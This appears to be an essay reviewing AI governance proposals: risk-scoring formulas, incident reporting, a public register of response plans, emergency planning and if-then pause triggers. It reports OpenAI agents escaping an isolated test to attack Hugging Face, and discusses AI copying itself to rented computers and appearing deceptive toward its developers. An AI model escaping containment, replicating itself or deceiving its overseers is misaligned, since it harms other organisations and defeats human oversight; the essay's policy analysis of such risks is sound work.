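C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how independently the model can act compared with the most autonomous AI so far. R also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many people and systems the model could affect compared with the most widely used AI. Suppose C is 100 and A is 0.8. If the model is in fairly wide use, with an R of 0.5, it scores 40. The same model in a sealed test environment, with an R of 0.02, scores 1.6.

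Another measure counts hours of testing and gives more weight to testers with more independence and better access. In Mehta's illustration, an hour with full access counts five times as much as an hour with customer access. A hundred hours by a fully independent outsider with customer access would count as 20, while a hundred hours by an in-house team with full access and an independence weight of 0.5 would count as 50. The last measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor scores would lead to tighter isolation, more audits or slower release, and requirements would rise across the industry when AI was improving unusually fast.

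The break-in at Hugging Face shows the main difficulty with the first formula. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in an isolated test, so their score would have been near zero shortly before they attacked another company. Mehta foresees part of this problem and would set a minimum value of R for very capable models and recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed. But a coordinator can't recalculate the score after an escape that the company hasn't noticed.

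The comparison with banks is also imperfect because capital can absorb a loss after it happens, while extra testing only makes a loss less likely. Another problem is that A and R compare a model with the leading models at the time. As newer systems become more autonomous, an old model's score falls even though it is just as dangerous as before.

The route for warnings seems more useful than the formulas, and a government could try it first. Mehta suggests two American agencies, one that handles export controls and one that handles AI standards and testing, but says that neither has the authority to demand incident reports. He therefore proposes a voluntary trial that could later become law. Supervisors with legal powers enforced the banking rules he takes as his model, and governments agreed on those rules only after the crisis.

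### Plans that others can see

A company's plan may depend on what others do. Suppose an AI copies itself to rented computers but does not get more capable. Its developer might expect the cloud provider to shut the computers down, while the provider waits for the police and the police wait for technical advice. Mengesha argues that company policies specify triggers but don't prepare companies to respond jointly with others. The groups involved would then have their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis, or act without knowing what the others intended.

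He proposes a public register of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials would look for gaps and for plans that relied on each other. The most sensitive responses could stay confidential.

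To discourage empty promises, a participant might put up a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Good plans could also count in a company's favour when it bid for government contracts. Somebody would still have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and a company about to lose its bond would surely dispute the decision. Even without bonds, the register would have some value because anyone could compare a company's earlier plan with its later conduct.

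Mengesha also explains why companies avoid precise triggers. Vagueness leaves managers free to respond to competitors and gives them more bargaining power with regulators, and a trigger that goes off needlessly damages the scheme's credibility. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a deeper problem. In experiments based on climate change, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Companies that disagree about where AI becomes dangerous could fail in the same way, which is a reason to agree on an imperfect shared threshold before trying to perfect it.

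### Faster governments and emergency plans

Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans for outcomes of very rapid AI progress such as mass job losses, conflict between states and loss of control. They also suggest rehearsing such a crisis in war games. Officials could agree with data centre operators on procedures for pausing particular AI research. They could also limit how much AI abilities may increase in a given period. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as they already do at American nuclear plants.

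Their estimate of how fast progress could become shows why ordinary deadlines might be too long. Progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI fully automated AI research, returns to research stayed at the levels one study found in past data, and nothing else got in the way. A company that took the full fifteen days to report an incident would then be reporting it after as much progress as takes five months at today's pace. They call the evidence preliminary, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent any such acceleration. But a plan for that situation would need continuous monitoring and officials who could act the same day.

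They also want governments to use AI safely in policymaking to respond faster. AI could help officials read incident reports or compare options, but this would make governments more dependent on the technology they were trying to control. A government would need at least some people who could handle an emergency without it.

Chan and colleagues explain what to measure more clearly than when to act, and they do not specify the level at which a government should pause anything. A full if-then plan would need to state that level and name the official who decides.

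### Drafting policy before a warning shot

A draft law can be ready long before there is enough support to pass it. In April 2008 two officials at the US Treasury wrote a short memo, "Break the Glass", on what to do if the banking system came close to collapse. They mainly proposed that the government buy $500 billion of mortgage investments from banks. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, and Congress authorised a $700 billion programme 18 days later. Less than two weeks after that, the Treasury switched to buying shares in banks, which the memo had listed as an alternative.

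Because of the memo, officials had already compared the main options and could switch when their first choice looked wrong. It did not make the programme popular, and Congress might have acted without it. An AI version could include a legal definition of the emergency, the powers officials would need and a date when those powers expire. The expiry date matters because a frightened legislature may pass whatever is proposed, including powers that somebody wanted for other reasons.

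A few lawyers and engineers could draft a usable bill in months, so this kind of preparation needs only weak support from premise 1. But the bill will be far less useful if it relies on untrained inspectors or equipment that does not exist. In 2008 the Treasury already had money, staff and close contact with the banks, but few governments know the AI companies that well.

### Disputed tests and late triggers

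Anthropic's ambiguous results suggest that even a carefully chosen sign may never appear clearly. One option is for a company to act when it can no longer rule out the danger, as Anthropic did with weapons advice in 2025 and OpenAI did with hacking in 2026. This works for precautions that a company is willing to pay for itself, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival or a foreign government to stop work. Karnofsky thinks there could be a long period when a company can't show that its AI is safe but can't yet show that it is dangerous, and that a company that paused alone during this period might seem to be raising a false alarm.

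Public plans could allow for that period by tightening measures in steps. Doubt about a model's safety might trigger outside testing and tighter security. Stronger evidence of danger could stop its release, and only clear evidence of extreme danger would halt training across the industry. A disagreement over one test would then affect only the next step. However, each step would need its own test and deadline, which would give companies more chances to argue.

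Another worry is that people will treat triggers as permission to do nothing until one goes off. The online post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers for a pause that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. It says AI has since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, so companies should pause now, as such a person would have demanded.

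Choosing the right signs is easy after they have appeared. Oren Etzioni's canaries are a fairer test because he published them in 2020, and the one about conversation has clearly appeared without much effect on policy. But the post's example of apparent deception would have been a poor trigger for a halt, since a weak model can behave deceptively in an artificial test. People may be right to reject an old threshold once they understand the danger better, but they should have to say what they have learned and name a new threshold at the same time.

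Some dangers don't suit triggers. Karnofsky excludes harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single incident marks an obvious moment to act. A list of triggers also leaves out dangers its writers didn't foresee, so it can't replace general monitoring or good security.

A commitment is less of an excuse for delay if it requires the measure to be ready when the sign appears. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of meeting its weapons standard in time. They were doing that work before any model had reached the threshold, because a company that missed the deadline was supposed to stop. A promise to start thinking about safeguards when the sign appears would not have given them a reason to hire early.
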